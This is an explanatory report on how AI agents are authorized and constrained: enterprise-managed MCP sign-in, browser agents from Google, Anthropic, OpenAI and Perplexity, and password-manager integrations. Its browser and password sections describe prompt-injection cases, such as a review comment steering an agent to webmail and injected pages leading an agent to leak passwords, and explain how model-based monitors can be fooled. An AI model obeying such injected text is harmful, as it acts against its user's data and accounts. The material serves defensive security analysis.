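Okta was still the only supported identity provider in late August. Tabata and Obuchi have been adding ID-JAG support to Keycloak, an open-source alternative, but in September its developers still labelled the feature experimental and advised against production use. Companies that use another provider therefore have to keep the ordinary approval screens, as do Okta customers for any service outside the list. The more enthusiastic claims deserve some caution, since Parecki, who proposed the extension and co-wrote the draft standard, is Okta's director of identity standards.

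Dynamic registration doesn't work with the scheme. The ID-JAG must contain the client's identifier at the file store, so the identity provider has to know it beforehand. Parecki and colleagues recommend the flow only for clients that can store a secret securely. Other clients should send the user to an approval page as before.

### The employer's threat model

The extension keeps most of the standard flow's defences but protects the employer instead of the user. The employer owns the data, and an employee can put it at risk, even with good intentions, by connecting something the employer hasn't approved or by using a personal account instead of a work account. For example, an analyst who links a personal file store to the company's Claude account can move the contents of contracts out of the employer's control just by asking for a summary and saving it there.

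The extension handles mixed accounts fairly well. The employee no longer chooses an account on an approval page, because the ID-JAG specifies the work identity. Anthropic also lets administrators require a given connector (its term for an MCP connection in Claude) to connect only through the identity provider.

The extension does less about unapproved connections. Anthropic's *Authorize MCP connectors for your entire organization*, a help page for administrators, notes that staff can still add personal connectors beyond those the company provides. The extension makes approved connections easier to use, which probably makes staff less tempted to seek others, but an employer who wants to block the others needs separate controls. The central record also covers only connections that pass through the identity provider, so an investigator would have to look elsewhere for an unapproved tool.

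### If the identity provider fails

Because every decision goes through the identity provider, an outage there can interrupt every connection. Access tokens already issued keep working until they expire, but Claude can't get new ID-JAGs. Anthropic lets administrators leave ordinary browser sign-in on as a fallback. Claude then tries the identity provider first and asks the employee to sign in individually if that fails.

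The fallback to an individual sign-in lets employees choose which account to use, which the employer wanted to prevent. If Claude also treats a policy refusal as a failure, an employee whom the identity provider refused might be able to try again on the file store's own approval page. An administrator can prevent both by requiring the identity provider, but then its outages will interrupt access.

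A break-in at the identity provider would be worse than an outage, because the intruder could add an account to any group and so gain access to any approved server. Most of this risk already existed, since the same intruder could use single sign-on to enter the file store as an employee. The damage is also limited to one company, because each customer has its own list of trusted providers.

The extension concentrates more power in the client. Claude holds a long-lived refresh token for each employee, which it can exchange for an ID-JAG to any server the policy allows. The identity provider must check that the token belongs to the client presenting it, so a stolen refresh token isn't enough by itself. A thief who also had Claude's credentials could reach every server approved for that employee, including ones the employee had never used. Under the standard flow, the same thief would find tokens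 only for servers the employee had chosen to connect.

### What the employee gives up

WorkOS supports the extension but points out that the approval screen also gave users a chance to notice something wrong and decline. In the standard flow, the user sees a separate request when the agent first tries to save a file. With managed authorization, an administrator chooses beforehand which permissions Claude may request, and the employee might never learn that Claude can write to the store.

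The usual reply is that the employee was the wrong person to ask. The Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body, calls individual consent "the wrong model" for companies, even when the connection is approved. This is persuasive for contracts that belong to the employer, because an employee has no particular standing to decide which software companies may process them and often lacks the information to judge.

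The argument for central approval is less persuasive when it comes to mistakes. An administrator who grants too broad a scope grants it to everyone in the group at once, and nobody later in the process can object. Anthropic suggests piloting a connector with one team first, which would catch some of these errors. Anthropic also complains in the announcement that individual approvals keep most available tools "switched off". Security staff might reasonably find some of that useful, since an agent can't misuse a connection that nobody made. The employer could still tell employees what is connected and let them turn it off, without letting them approve new connections.

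### The connection and the action

The identity provider decides whether a client may connect to a server and with which scopes, but takes no part in the requests that follow. The specification, as quoted in Aptible's *MCP's new enterprise auth solves the easy problem* (2026), limits the provider's visibility to "the process of issuing the access token".

Aptible, which sells a gateway that inspects those requests, gives an example from its own work. An agent that updated customer records began marking the wrong accounts. Staff saw in the company's log of tool calls that the agent was searching by first name instead of email address and picking the wrong match. They corrected its instructions and used the same log to find and reverse the bad updates. An identity provider's log would have recorded that the connection was authorized, but not how the agent searched.

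Other critics make the same objection, sometimes too strongly. Rebholz's *Anthropic Enterprise-Managed Auth* compares the feature to an on/off switch and warns of a false sense of security, because Slack's tools range from reading messages to sending them in the user's name. Anthropic's help page now describes choosing permissions for each connector and narrowing them by role, which partly answers his objection. The draft standard also lets the identity provider grant one group read access and another write access. Babu's *Your IdP authorized the connection, not the action* states the limit more exactly, explaining that the policy can be only as fine as the scopes the server offers and that the provider applies it when it issues the grant, not at each call.

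The service can still enforce its own permissions. Notion checks what each person can access on every request, so an agent can't open a page that its user couldn't. This check doesn't help when the user should be able to delete a page but the agent shouldn't.

Giving agents less power than their users requires a way to distinguish the two. The ID-JAG names the employee and the client, and has an optional field for a separate actor such as an agent, but Parecki and colleagues leave the rules for that field to later work. MintMCP's *Cross app access (XAA)*, the documentation for another gateway, excludes agents that work for no particular person, because the identity provider would have no human to name.

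### How quickly access ends

When an employee leaves, the company can remove that person from the identity provider instead of from each service separately. The identity provider will then refuse to issue new ID-JAGs for that person. This doesn't immediately revoke tokens that clients already hold, although the extension's documentation describes the revocation as "taking effect immediately across all MCP clients".

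Suppose Okta issues an ID-JAG just before an administrator removes the employee. The client can redeem it until it expires, and the resulting access token then runs for its full life. Unless the service cancels the token early, the longest delay is:

`longest delay = ID-JAG lifetime + access token lifetime`

The draft's sample responses use lifetimes of 300 seconds for the ID-JAG and 86,400 seconds for the access token, for a total delay of 24 hours and 5 minutes. These values are examples, and the draft sets no maximum for either. With a one-hour access token, the delay falls to 65 minutes.

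Anthropic's answer is to use short-lived tokens. Claude can fetch a new ID-JAG without involving the employee, so a token can expire every hour without requiring an extra login. According to Anthropic's launch post, administrators can shorten these lifetimes, but according to its developer guide, the service's authorization server sets the access token's lifetime. The employer's identity provider controls only the ID-JAG's lifetime. A company that wants one-hour tokens from the file store may therefore have to ask the file store's provider for them.

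When a departing employee's access must end urgently, the administrator can also end it at the service. An Exa customer can end a member's managed access by removing them in Okta or from the team in Exa. Closing the employee's Claude account would stop Claude from using a remaining token, but it would not stop a thief who had copied the token.

Even a one-day delay is better than the standard flow, where a forgotten refresh token at one of a dozen services might keep working for months. Parecki and colleagues advise against authorization servers issuing refresh tokens in exchange for an ID-JAG, so that the client has to return to the identity provider, where the employer can refuse access.

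## Browser agents: working in the user's signed-in browser

A managed MCP connection works only if the service supports it, and most websites probably never will. A browser agent reads pages, clicks and types in the user's signed-in browser, so it can work on sites without MCP support. *Future Mode Part 2* (Berschadski, 2026), a post for Google's business customers, gives the example of finance staff who collect invoices from one billing site after another. A browser agent could do this even on the website of a small supplier that may never build an MCP server.

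Users can also watch a browser agent work. Chrome's agent lists each step in a work log, and the user can pause it, take over or stop it. Most people will find clicks on a familiar page easier to follow than the data in a tool call, but this is less useful when the agent works out of view. OpenAI's store listing for its Chrome extension, *ChatGPT*, advertises that the agent can work in the background while the user browses. OpenAI also offers a browser on a remote computer, which keeps running when the user's own computer is off.

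OpenAI's help page for its remote browser, *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, advises users to choose a connected app or plugin when one supports the task directly. The browser is therefore useful mainly for tasks that no app or plugin supports. A proposed standard called WebMCP would let a web page offer tools to an agent, but according to OpenAI's *Using site tools in the ChatGPT desktop app*, the site has to provide each tool, and the tool works only on the page that provides it.

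### Limits without scopes

Without scopes to narrow it, the agent's access can be very broad. When a user installs OpenAI's extension, Chrome may ask them to let the extension "read and change all your data on all websites", manage downloads and read browsing history from every signed-in device, according to OpenAI's June 2026 guide, *Codex Chrome extension*. OpenAI then narrows this access with its own prompts and lists. As with Cronofy's calendar access, the permission is much broader than the intended use, so the developer's software has to limit it.

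Browsers already enforce a strong boundary between websites, called the same-origin policy. It stops a script from one *origin* (the combination of scheme, host and port that identifies a website to the browser) from reading another origin's data, so a script on a news page can't read the webmail open in the next tab. But it doesn't stop a person or an agent from reading the webmail and typing its contents into the news site. In *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark for such transfers and found that existing agentic browsers frequently made them, even without an attack.

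Banning every transfer of information between origins would make the agents much less useful. For example, an agent asked to collect ingredients from a recipe site and order them from a grocer has to move information from one origin to the other. The browser therefore needs a way to identify which transfers are part of the task.

### Chrome's second model and its origin sets

*Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, December 2025) describes the two main parts of Google's answer. Google designed both on the assumption that a prompt injection may manipulate the *planner*, the Gemini model that reads pages and proposes actions.

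One of Chrome's safeguards is the User Alignment Critic, a separate model built with Gemini. Before Chrome carries out an action, the critic checks whether it serves the user's stated goal and approves or rejects it. The critic receives only metadata about the action, not the unfiltered page. After a rejection, the planner can revise its plan, and after repeated failures it can hand the task back to the user.

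The critic doesn't see the page, so an injection there can't reach it directly. But the planner has read the page, and it proposes the actions that the critic judges. The critic also has less information for judging them. If a seller's text leads the planner to conclude that the user wants the more expensive of two shirts, adding it to the cart looks like ordinary shopping. *SPIDES* (2026), a paper on controlling how information moves through browser agents, raises a similar objection to another defence, which derives its limits from the user's task. The paper points out that hostile content can still influence actions inside those limits. The objection seems to apply to Chrome's critic too.

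The other part, *Agent Origin Sets*, limits where the agent can work. For each task, Chrome keeps a set of read-only origins, whose content the model may read, and a set of read-writable origins, where it may also click and type. A *gating function* determines which of the sites the planner proposes are relevant to the task. Like the critic, it receives no untrusted web content.

Suppose a user asks Chrome to find a T-shirt that a review site recommends and add it to the cart at a clothing shop. The same browser is signed in to the user's webmail. Under the full design, the task would go roughly like this:

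1. The planner proposes the two sites. The gating function accepts both, and Chrome makes the review site read-only and the shop read-writable.
2. The planner reads the review. An advertisement on the page sits in an *iframe*, a page embedded in another, and comes from a third origin. Chrome leaves it out of what the model sees, along with any instructions in it.
3. A visitor's comment under the review tells the agent to open the user's webmail. The comment belongs to the review site's own origin, so the planner does see it. If the planner complies, a variant of the critic checks whether webmail is relevant to the task before Chrome goes there, and should refuse.
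4. The planner moves on to the shop. Web addresses written by a model can carry private information to whoever runs the site, so Chrome's code accepts only known, public ones.
5. The planner chooses a size and adds the shirt to the cart, after the critic has approved each action.
6. At the payment page the agent stops and asks the user to finish.

If *R* is the read-only set and *W* the read-writable set, the rule is:

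`may read: R ∪ W`

`may act: W`

In this task, *R* contains the review site and *W* contains the shop, so the agent can send information only to the shop. Even if a stranger controlled the planner, the planner couldn't copy the user's mail into a form on the review site, because it can't read the mail or type in the form.

The sets help much less if the hostile comment is on the shop's own product page. The agent is allowed to read and act there, and the user's delivery address and past orders may well be on the same origin. *SPIDES* identifies this gap in SOPGuard, a defence Wang and colleagues built for an open-source browser. SOPGuard tracks data between origins, so it misses leaks within one. Webmail is a particularly bad case, since reading a message and forwarding it to a stranger happen on the same site.

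For actions inside a permitted site, Chrome relies on the critic and on asking the user. It asks for confirmation before the agent visits sensitive sites on a fixed list, such as those for banking or medical records. It also asks before Google Password Manager signs in to a site, and it doesn't show the model the password. Before purchases, messages and other consequential steps, the agent "will try to pause", in Parker's words, and either get permission or leave the step to the user. This wording is weaker because no fixed list can cover every button on the web that triggers such a step.

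### What Google has released since

Google's first version tracked only the read-writable set. In the T-shirt task, that would still have confined clicks and typing to approved sites, but Chrome had no read-only set to use to hide the advertisement in step 2. The sets also didn't limit which pages could supply the information that the agent typed into the shop. Parker explains that before tuning the guardrails, Google wanted to see how they affected real tasks.

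Google launched the agent as auto browse on 28 January 2026. Bloomberg's *Google Chrome's AI Agent Can Now Browse Web on Behalf of Users* (2026) reported shopping among its uses. By August, auto browse included the critic, and Chrome's history marked pages that the agent had opened in the background. Berschadski also writes that Google is extending the limits that keep the agent to origins relevant to the task, but does not mention a separate read-only set. It is therefore unclear whether Chrome now hides unrelated frames from the model.

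Businesses that pay for Chrome Enterprise Premium can apply their rules against data leaks to the agent as well as to staff. Berschadski promises that if an employee isn't authorized to export some data, the employee's agent won't be either. Like Notion's permission checks, this usefully limits the agent to the employee's own permissions, but it doesn't restrict the agent any further.

### Claude in Chrome

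Anthropic's browser agent is an extension, so Anthropic can't redesign the browser for it as Google can for Gemini. Claude sees a page by taking screenshots of the tabs it is working in. Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely* warns that everything visible in those tabs becomes part of the conversation. That would include the advertisement that Chrome's full design hides from Gemini.

Anthropic puts more weight on permissions that the user can set. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* describes three modes:

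- **Manually approve.** Claude asks before it acts. In the older side panel, it first proposes a plan that names the websites it will use, then works within the plan once the user approves it. The newer panel has no plan. Claude asks about each action, and the user can allow it once, allow everything on that website, or deny it.
- **Automatically approve.** Claude checks each action for danger, such as signs of prompt injection or of data leaving, and blocks what it judges unsafe. It then looks for a safer way or asks the user. If it keeps running into blocks, it goes back to asking about every step.
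- **Skip all approvals.** Claude doesn't pause, and nothing checks its actions automatically.

Automatic approval, in which a model reviews the agent's actions, is the default in the newer panel, which runs as a session of Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general work. Most individual subscribers and Team customers now have that panel, while Enterprise customers keep the older one until an owner switches. Unlike Chrome's critic, the reviewing model can see the latest screenshot, so it can detect that a button labelled "continue" actually places an order, which metadata alone might not reveal. However, this also exposes it to the same hostile page as the agent it is supposed to restrain.

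On some websites, Claude needs approval for every action. The user can allow one action, always allow actions on the site, or decline. "Always allow" lasts until the user removes the site from a list in the extension's settings. Even with this permission, Claude asks before downloading a file, entering potentially sensitive information or granting an authorization. The authorization check should cover OAuth approval pages, which the agent could otherwise click through by itself.

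Anthropic's account of these rules is contradictory. It says that Claude never pauses in Skip mode, but also that Claude needs explicit permission in every mode to change permission settings, grant authorizations or enter potentially sensitive information. The safety page bars Claude from entering sensitive data at all. The permissions guide prohibits purchases, but Anthropic's Chrome Web Store listing, *Claude*, tells users that Claude will ask before buying anything.

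Other prohibited actions include creating accounts, permanently deleting emails or files, making financial trades, and completing instructions from emails or web content. Read strictly, the last rule would stop Claude from following the directions on a form. Anthropic presumably means prompt injection, in which case Claude has to recognise an injection before it can obey the rule.

Employers get firmer controls. An administrator can limit Claude to a list of approved sites, or block sites even if the employee has approved them. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome admin controls* recommends starting with a restrictive list. The same lists apply to a second browser built into the Claude desktop app. If an employee types a blocked address there, the page still opens, but with a notice of the company's policy and Claude's tools switched off. The block restricts the agent more than the employee, unlike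 Chrome's promise about exporting data.

### OpenAI's three browsers

OpenAI launched its own browser, Atlas, in October 2025. Its agent mode opened with a warning that attackers might get past the safeguards and "take actions as you on logged in sites", as quoted in Axios' *What to know about Atlas, OpenAI's new web browser* (2025). OpenAI set 9 August 2026 as Atlas's last day and, according to its *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work*, moved the agent's work into ChatGPT and its coding agent, Codex.

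The agent now has three browsers, which differ mainly in whose sessions it uses. The Chrome extension works in the user's own signed-in Chrome. The desktop app has a built-in browser that keeps separate browsing data, according to OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app*. The cloud browser runs on a remote computer, with its own cookies and none of the user's existing sign-ins. In July, according to an earlier edition of OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, the cloud browser stopped whenever a website required sign-in. By late November, users could sign in there, and the session persisted for later tasks until it expired or the user cleared it.

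All three ask by default before using a new website. In the extension, the user can allow a host for the current chat, always allow it, or decline. A setting that turns off these questions is labeled "Elevated Risk". The cloud browser has a middle option, "Auto approve", in which ChatGPT reviews the address and asks only if it seems unsafe.

These controls on the cloud browser appear to be fairly new. Michael and Roesner (2026) tested ChatGPT's agent mode in May and June for *How Agents Ask for Permission* and found no way for users to set a permission policy for its remote browser.

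Even on a site the user has allowed, OpenAI's cloud browser asks for confirmation before a payment, a booking or anything else that is hard to reverse. A user who always allows an airline's website should still be asked before the agent buys a ticket. This roughly corresponds to separate read and write scopes, except that OpenAI's agent has to determine which clicks need confirmation.

OpenAI's *Manage browser and computer use in your Enterprise workspace* describes finer rules for administrators. They can allow or block access, uploads, downloads and debugging tools for each origin, and a block overrides any conflicting rule. They can also make an ordinary site approval expire after one *turn* (the agent's work on a single message) or after one conversation. MCP's step-up flow never withdraws a permission when a task ends, but an employer can do so with these expiry settings, unless it also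 lets staff save permanent approvals.

After an administrator allows a site, the employee may still be asked to approve it. Enterprise-managed MCP removes this second approval. OpenAI keeps it, which means more interruptions but gives the employee a chance to object.

OpenAI's documents conflict on whether users can save approvals for browser history, uploads and downloads. The June guide says users cannot permanently approve reading browser history, and the store listing says ChatGPT will always ask before using history, uploads or downloads. But the administrators' page from November says employers can decide whether staff may save approvals for all three across every website.

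### Perplexity's Comet

Comet is a complete browser from the AI search company Perplexity. Accounts differ on how often it asks for permission. The Hans India article *Perplexity's Comet Assistant Gets Major Upgrade With More Transparency, Control and Safety* reported that after a November 2025 update, users could do a task themselves, let Comet act once or give it ongoing permission. Comet would also ask before signing in to accounts or making purchases. Evoke Security (2025), a security company, writes that Perplexity's design also requires confirmation before Comet sends emails or changes the calendar.

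*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of deployed agents, contrasts Comet with ChatGPT, which has approval gates, and describes Comet as proceeding on its own once started. In the survey's detailed entry, AI Agent Index's *Comet*, the testers report that they never saw it ask for approval, though it showed a record of its actions and could be stopped at any time. They may have used an older version or tasks that didn't trigger a prompt, so their experience doesn't disprove Perplexity's account. It does suggest that a user can get a fair amount of work done in Comet without being asked for approval.

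Comet users can block the assistant on chosen sites or stop it from acting on the web, according to TestingCatalog's *Comet update centralizes data controls with Privacy Snapshot*. According to Perplexity's *Managing Comet Assistant permissions*, an organization's administrators can disable browser control, require the user's consent case by case, or restrict the assistant to certain domains.

### A hostile page and a trusted browser

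The four companies defend against much the same attacker, someone who can put text in front of the agent. Parker lists malicious sites, embedded third-party content and user reviews as sources of such text. An honest site can also carry an attack, as the clothing shop does when a customer writes a review containing instructions for the agent. Anthropic calls prompt injection the biggest risk for these tools, and OpenAI tells users to treat page content as untrusted.

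The user, the browser maker and the model provider are trusted parties. Users have to notice a wrong address, read the confirmation and refuse when they should. Anthropic also holds them responsible for everything Claude does in the browser on their behalf, including purchases and messages. The companies trust the model not to act maliciously more than they trust it to avoid mistakes. Google's confirmations, for example, also guard against the model's errors.

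Users have to trust the provider of a browser agent with the page content it receives. Anthropic can keep a copy of the screenshot that its automatic check uses. OpenAI stores text and screenshots that become part of a task, but doesn't keep a separate, complete record of what the agent does in Chrome. An OAuth scope limited to calendar availability would keep the rest of the calendar from both the AI company and a thief. With a browser agent, the company receives whatever is on the calendar page when the user opens it.

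### Which limits depend on a model's judgement

Michael and Roesner distinguish between checks by ordinary code, an AI model and the user. Ordinary code gives the same answer each time, however persuasive the page is. A model can handle situations nobody listed in advance, but an attacker can keep adjusting the text until it passes the check. *Building Browser Agents* (2025) similarly argues that defences based on detecting attacks make them less likely to succeed but do not eliminate that type of attack.

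In several places, Google states which kind of check it uses. Anthropic and OpenAI mostly don't, so their rows in the table are based partly on how the features appear to work. Comet is missing because Perplexity's descriptions are too general to show which kind of check it uses.

| Limit | Part enforced by code | Part that rests on a model |
|---|---|---|
| Chrome's origin sets | Keeping the agent to the listed sites | Judging which sites are relevant |
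| Chrome's confirmations | The list of sensitive sites | Recognising purchases, messages and other serious steps |
| Chrome's User Alignment Critic | Withholding page content from the critic | Approving or rejecting each action |
| Claude's site permissions | Users' and administrators' lists | None, once the list exists |
| Claude's automatic approval | Little that Anthropic describes | Judging whether each action is safe |
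| OpenAI's site permissions | Saved choices and administrators' rules | Reviewing addresses under "Auto approve" |
| OpenAI's confirmations | Little that OpenAI describes | Recognising actions that are hard to reverse |

Code can enforce a list of sites well because the browser has the address of the site it is on. It is much harder for code to determine what a click will do. A "Submit" button might send a search or a mortgage application, and websites have no standard label that distinguishes the two. Makers of browser agents therefore use code mainly to control which sites the agent can visit, and a model to decide what it may do there. Google offers researchers up to $20,000 for demonstrating a serious breach of its boundaries.

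The same list can be too strict for one user and too loose for another. Michael and Roesner give the example of a rule that lets an agent send passport details only to recognised airlines. This would hinder someone who books through a specialist travel company, and would be too loose for someone who never wants an agent to send passport details. Letting users write their own rules solves this but gives them more work. In the commercial agents Michael and Roesner tested, users usually had to choose between frequent prompts and an automatic reviewer that they could not inspect and could adjust only slightly.

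Users can set a firm limit without writing any rules by controlling which accounts the browser is signed in to. Anthropic recommends a separate browser profile without access to banking, health or government accounts. Atlas had a logged-out mode, described in OpenAI's *Using Ask ChatGPT sidebar and ChatGPT agent on Atlas*, in which the agent used none of the existing cookies. OpenAI's cloud browser starts without the user's sessions and gains one each time the user signs in. An agent with no cookie for the bank can't move money there, even if text on a web page leads it to try. But each account the user signs in to gives the agent all of that account's powers, and in the cloud browser the account stays signed in for the next task.

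## Password managers: signing in without showing the agent the password

A browser agent usually has to stop when it reaches a login page. The user can type the password or give it to the agent to type. The user can also use a password manager, which stores passwords in an encrypted *vault* and fills them in on websites. The agent requests a sign-in, the user approves it, and the password manager fills in the password while the agent isn't looking at the page.

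1Password, which sells a password manager, launched a sign-in feature for Anthropic's agent, Claude, on 16 July 2026. *1Password for Claude* (Cohen and Culea, 2026) describes the aim as letting Claude use a login without the password ever entering the model or its memory.

### Why a model shouldn't hold a password

A model's *context* is the text and images it uses to choose its next action. A password typed into a chat becomes part of the context, so it is usually sent to the AI company's servers. It may also stay in the saved conversation, in logs, or in notes the agent keeps for later tasks. In *The security principles guiding 1Password’s approach to AI*, DePriest (2025) argues that passwords don't belong in the context because models run in "untrusted inference environments" with open-ended memory.

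People paste their passwords anyway, because it's annoying when an agent stops halfway through a job. Nancy Wang, 1Password's chief technology officer, warned in *Closing the credential risk gap for AI agents using a browser* (2025) that this scatters passwords across agents, prompts and logs. Users then can't easily count the copies or revoke them.

A model can also be manipulated into giving a password away, for example by a prompt injection that leads it to type the password into a form on an attacker's site. Training can make the model less likely to comply, but an agent can't give away a password it never had.

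DePriest also wants to keep the model out of the approval step. If the agent asks for permission in a chat message, its description may not match what the user is granting. 1Password therefore shows the request in a prompt from its own app, where ordinary code determines what the user sees.

### One sign-in, step by step

Suppose the owner of a small business asks Claude to summarise the month's revenue from the payments company Stripe, an example Cohen and Culea use. The owner has a Mac with both companies' desktop apps and browser extensions. According to 1Password's account of the security design, the sign-in then works like this:

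1. Before its first request, the Claude app pairs with the 1Password app. 1Password identifies it by *code signing*, a check by the operating system that shows who published a program and whether anyone has altered it since. The program must be on 1Password's list of partners and come from Anthropic's verified Apple developer team. The owner confirms the pairing once for each 1Password account.
2. When a task begins, Claude names a new agent session, and 1Password creates cryptographic keys for that session alone. Every later request must prove that it comes from a holder of those keys.
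3. At Stripe's login page, Claude asks to sign in and can attach a short reason. 1Password treats the whole request as an untrusted claim. It uses the claim only to look up matching logins and displays it as plain text, so nothing in it can release a password or imitate a 1Password button.
4. The 1Password app shows the owner the request and a suggested login. The owner can choose a different login, refuse, or approve with a fingerprint.
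5. The 1Password app encrypts the approved login and sends it to the 1Password extension in the browser. The program that relays the message can't read or change it.
6. Claude stops reading the page. The extension checks that the page matches a website saved with the login, fills in the login, submits the form and verifies that the submission happened.
7. Claude learns whether the sign-in succeeded and resumes work. After a failed submission, the extension clears everything it filled in before Claude looks again.

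The separate keys in step 2 stop an unrelated browser extension from posing as the agent and stop one agent session from using a login that the owner released to another session.

The site check in step 6 protects against fake login pages. A convincing copy of Stripe's login page might fool both Claude and the owner, but it has a different address, so the extension won't fill in the password. 1Password acknowledges in its guide to ordinary autofill that an attacker who controls a subdomain or part of the real site may still be able to capture a login.

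The owner can rely on the prompt to identify the login 1Password will release and the app that requested it, but the reason in step 3 deserves less trust. Displaying the reason as plain text keeps it from running as code, but it may still be a plausible lie if a hostile page has manipulated Claude.

The pause in step 6 depends on Anthropic's software. 1Password describes it as something the agent does, which the 1Password extension can't force. The pause matters because Claude reads pages by taking screenshots and websites usually show one-time codes in readable characters, so a screenshot at the wrong moment could capture the code.

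### What Claude can see, and for how long

Claude can list the logins the owner has approved. For each one, it sees the title, the username or email address, and the saved websites, which is enough to tell a business account from a personal one. Otherwise it receives only reports of success or failure.

The 1Password extension keeps an approved login encrypted in memory and never writes it to disk. It deletes the login when the agent signals that the task is complete, when the browser closes, or after nine hours, whichever comes first. The nine-hour limit is useful because an agent might crash or never signal that it has finished.

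That limit applies to the extension's copy of the login, not to the signed-in session at Stripe. Cohen and Culea write that access "ends when the task is complete", but this is true only of the password. Stripe decides how long its cookie lasts, and none of the seven steps signs the owner out, so the next agent to use that browser may find the account still open.

A related feature, Agentic Mode, protects the rest of the vault. The 1Password extension normally shows suggestions on login pages that fill in a password when clicked, and an agent controlling the browser could click them too. Researchers have shown the danger by steering Perplexity's Comet browser into a user's 1Password vault. In Agentic Mode, the extension removes its suggestions and notifications from the page, so the agent can use saved passwords only through the approval process above. The mode starts when a compatible agent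 takes control, even if the user never connected 1Password to Claude.

1Password's security page says Agentic Mode applies only to the tab the agent controls. But its setup guide warns that the user can't use the extension to sign in to other websites either, and has to close Claude's group of tabs to use it again.

The integration works only on Macs so far. According to the setup guide, it doesn't support passkeys, which replace the password with a secret key, and buttons such as "Sign in with Google" may not work. Anthropic's *Get started with 1Password for Claude* describes the feature as a beta that is off by default for Team and Enterprise customers. An employer that uses the business versions of both products has to turn it on in each.

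### The risks 1Password accepts

1Password lists four risks that the design doesn't remove. The first is a compromised Mac, where an attacker who can run programs as the user or as an administrator can interfere with the protections. MCP's maintainers similarly assume that a local server already has the user's own access.

The second is a compromised Claude app. 1Password checks the app's identity at pairing and afterwards trusts it to report its agent sessions accurately. A compromised app could request logins. The owner would still have to approve each release, which makes an attack harder, but the prompt would correctly name Claude, and an owner who has just given Claude a task would be expecting such a prompt.

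Third, the website and any script running on the login page receive the password. This happens whenever anyone signs in, with or without an agent. 1Password can choose the right page and clear a failed form, but it can't control what a legitimate site does with the password it receives.

The fourth matters most. Once Claude has signed in, only Anthropic's safeguards and the website's own rules limit what it does in the account. 1Password says its guarantees cover how it stores, releases and fills in the login, "not the agent's behavior once a session exists".

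The list assumes that 1Password's own software is secure, but the company had to fix its browser extension in 2026. According to 1Password's advisory, controlling a web address is not enough reason to let that address take part in unlocking the vault. The company narrowed the set of trusted addresses and told customers they didn't need to change any passwords.

### When the browser runs on another company's computer

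1Password's earlier design, Secure Agentic Autofill, dates from October 2025. Its first partner was Browserbase, which runs browsers for agents on its own computers. These browsers are *headless*, meaning they have no window on anyone's screen.

In this version, the 1Password extension runs inside the remote browser. According to 1Password's developer guide, the user's desktop app first checks that it is pairing with Director, Browserbase's agent-building service. Each time the agent needs to sign in, the desktop app asks the user for approval, then sends the login to the remote extension with end-to-end encryption. The app and extension change their encryption keys after every login to protect earlier logins if someone later breaks in.

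The agent and its model still don't receive the password. But the extension has to decrypt it to fill in the form, and here it does so on Browserbase's computer. With Claude, the password stays on the user's Mac until it goes to the website. 1Password warns Mac users that an attacker with enough control of the computer can defeat the design, and Browserbase presumably has that much control over its own machines. The user therefore has to trust Browserbase to run them honestly and keep intruders out.

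1Password notes that Browserbase may also be able to tell whether the vault contains a matching login, even if the user refuses the request. Someone who asks an agent to check a dating site might therefore reveal that they have an account there.

1Password (2026) announced in October that it was extending the approach to other companies' agents, including Meta's Muse, OpenAI's ChatGPT Work and SpaceXSI's Grok Bot. The user approves each request on their own device, and 1Password fills in the login without sending it to the agent. The approval rules may be looser than they are for Claude, however, because 1Password says that how often customers must approve access "may vary by integration".

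### When the assistant can open the vault

Other tools give the assistant the password itself. Bitwarden, another password manager, released an MCP server in July 2025 that connects an AI assistant to the user's vault. In Bitwarden's published demonstration, its founder had Claude unlock a vault, retrieve passwords and one-time codes, and create and edit logins.

The server runs on the user's computer and works through Bitwarden's command-line program. Bitwarden says this preserves "zero-knowledge" encryption, which means Bitwarden can't read the vault. But the model reads whatever the assistant retrieves, so if the model runs on an AI company's servers, the password is sent there. Bitwarden therefore strongly recommends using a model that runs on the user's own equipment.

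The setup guide that Bitwarden publishes with the code is hard to reconcile with that advice, because it recommends Claude Desktop, which normally uses Anthropic's servers. The user unlocks the vault and pastes a session token into Claude Desktop's settings file, so anyone who copies the file while the token is valid may be able to open the vault. The guide also warns that the assistant may reveal passwords in its answers.

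A user on Bitwarden's community forum argued that even a local model wouldn't solve the problem. In the user's view, an assistant that only looks up passwords is clumsier to use than Bitwarden's ordinary app, so a useful one also needs tools that can enter those passwords on websites. A prompt injection could then make the assistant leak a password through one of those tools, wherever the model runs. Bitwarden's staff replied that the server is optional and can run locally, which doesn't address the risk of prompt injection. Bitwarden's customer service later called the server a proof of concept, unsuitable for production use.

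Bitwarden's newer Agent Access toolkit, released in March 2026, is closer to 1Password's approach. The agent requests one login, the user approves the request, and the toolkit sends the login through an encrypted tunnel. Bitwarden's *Stop giving AI agents the keys to everything* describes how the toolkit then places the login in the environment of a program that the agent starts. For example, a script that updates a database can receive the password this way without the model reading it.

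This protects the password only if the program doesn't print it, and the agent may choose the program. The toolkit also has a simpler command that returns the password as text, which would put it in the model's context. Bitwarden advises against using that command with AI models when the other command would work. The toolkit is at an early test stage, and Bitwarden asks people to try it with sample data. A browser extension and a connection to Browserbase are still to come.

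Bitwarden offers Secrets Manager for jobs that run repeatedly without a person present. It gives a program ongoing access to keys and passwords, so the company using it has to decide in advance which ones the program may use.

HashiCorp, whose Vault product stores passwords and keys for companies, also offers an MCP server. HashiCorp's *Connect AI agents to Vault using the MCP server* uses GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, as its example and warns that Vault data passes through the model. The customer's Copilot plan determines how GitHub handles that data. Under business plans, GitHub guarantees that it won't train its models on the data, but it still receives the data.

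1Password won't provide raw passwords through MCP, but it can't stop others from building a tool that does. *op-mcp 0.1.0*, a program by an outside developer, gives Claude Code full access to 1Password's command-line program. Exposure depends on whether a tool returns the password or only uses it, because MCP itself doesn't require a password manager to expose anything. 1Password has its own MCP servers for coding agents, which Cohen and Culea describe as following the same principle as the Claude integration.

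The designs also ask the user to trust the model provider with different things:

| Design | What the model receives | What it assumes about the model provider |
|---|---|---|
| 1Password for Claude | Login title, username, saved websites and the result | Anthropic needn't keep the password safe, but its software must report sessions truthfully and pause during the fill |
| 1Password with Browserbase | The result of the sign-in | The provider needn't keep the password safe, but Browserbase must protect the remote browser |
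| Bitwarden's MCP server | Any vault item the assistant retrieves, including passwords | The provider must keep the passwords safe, unless the model runs locally |
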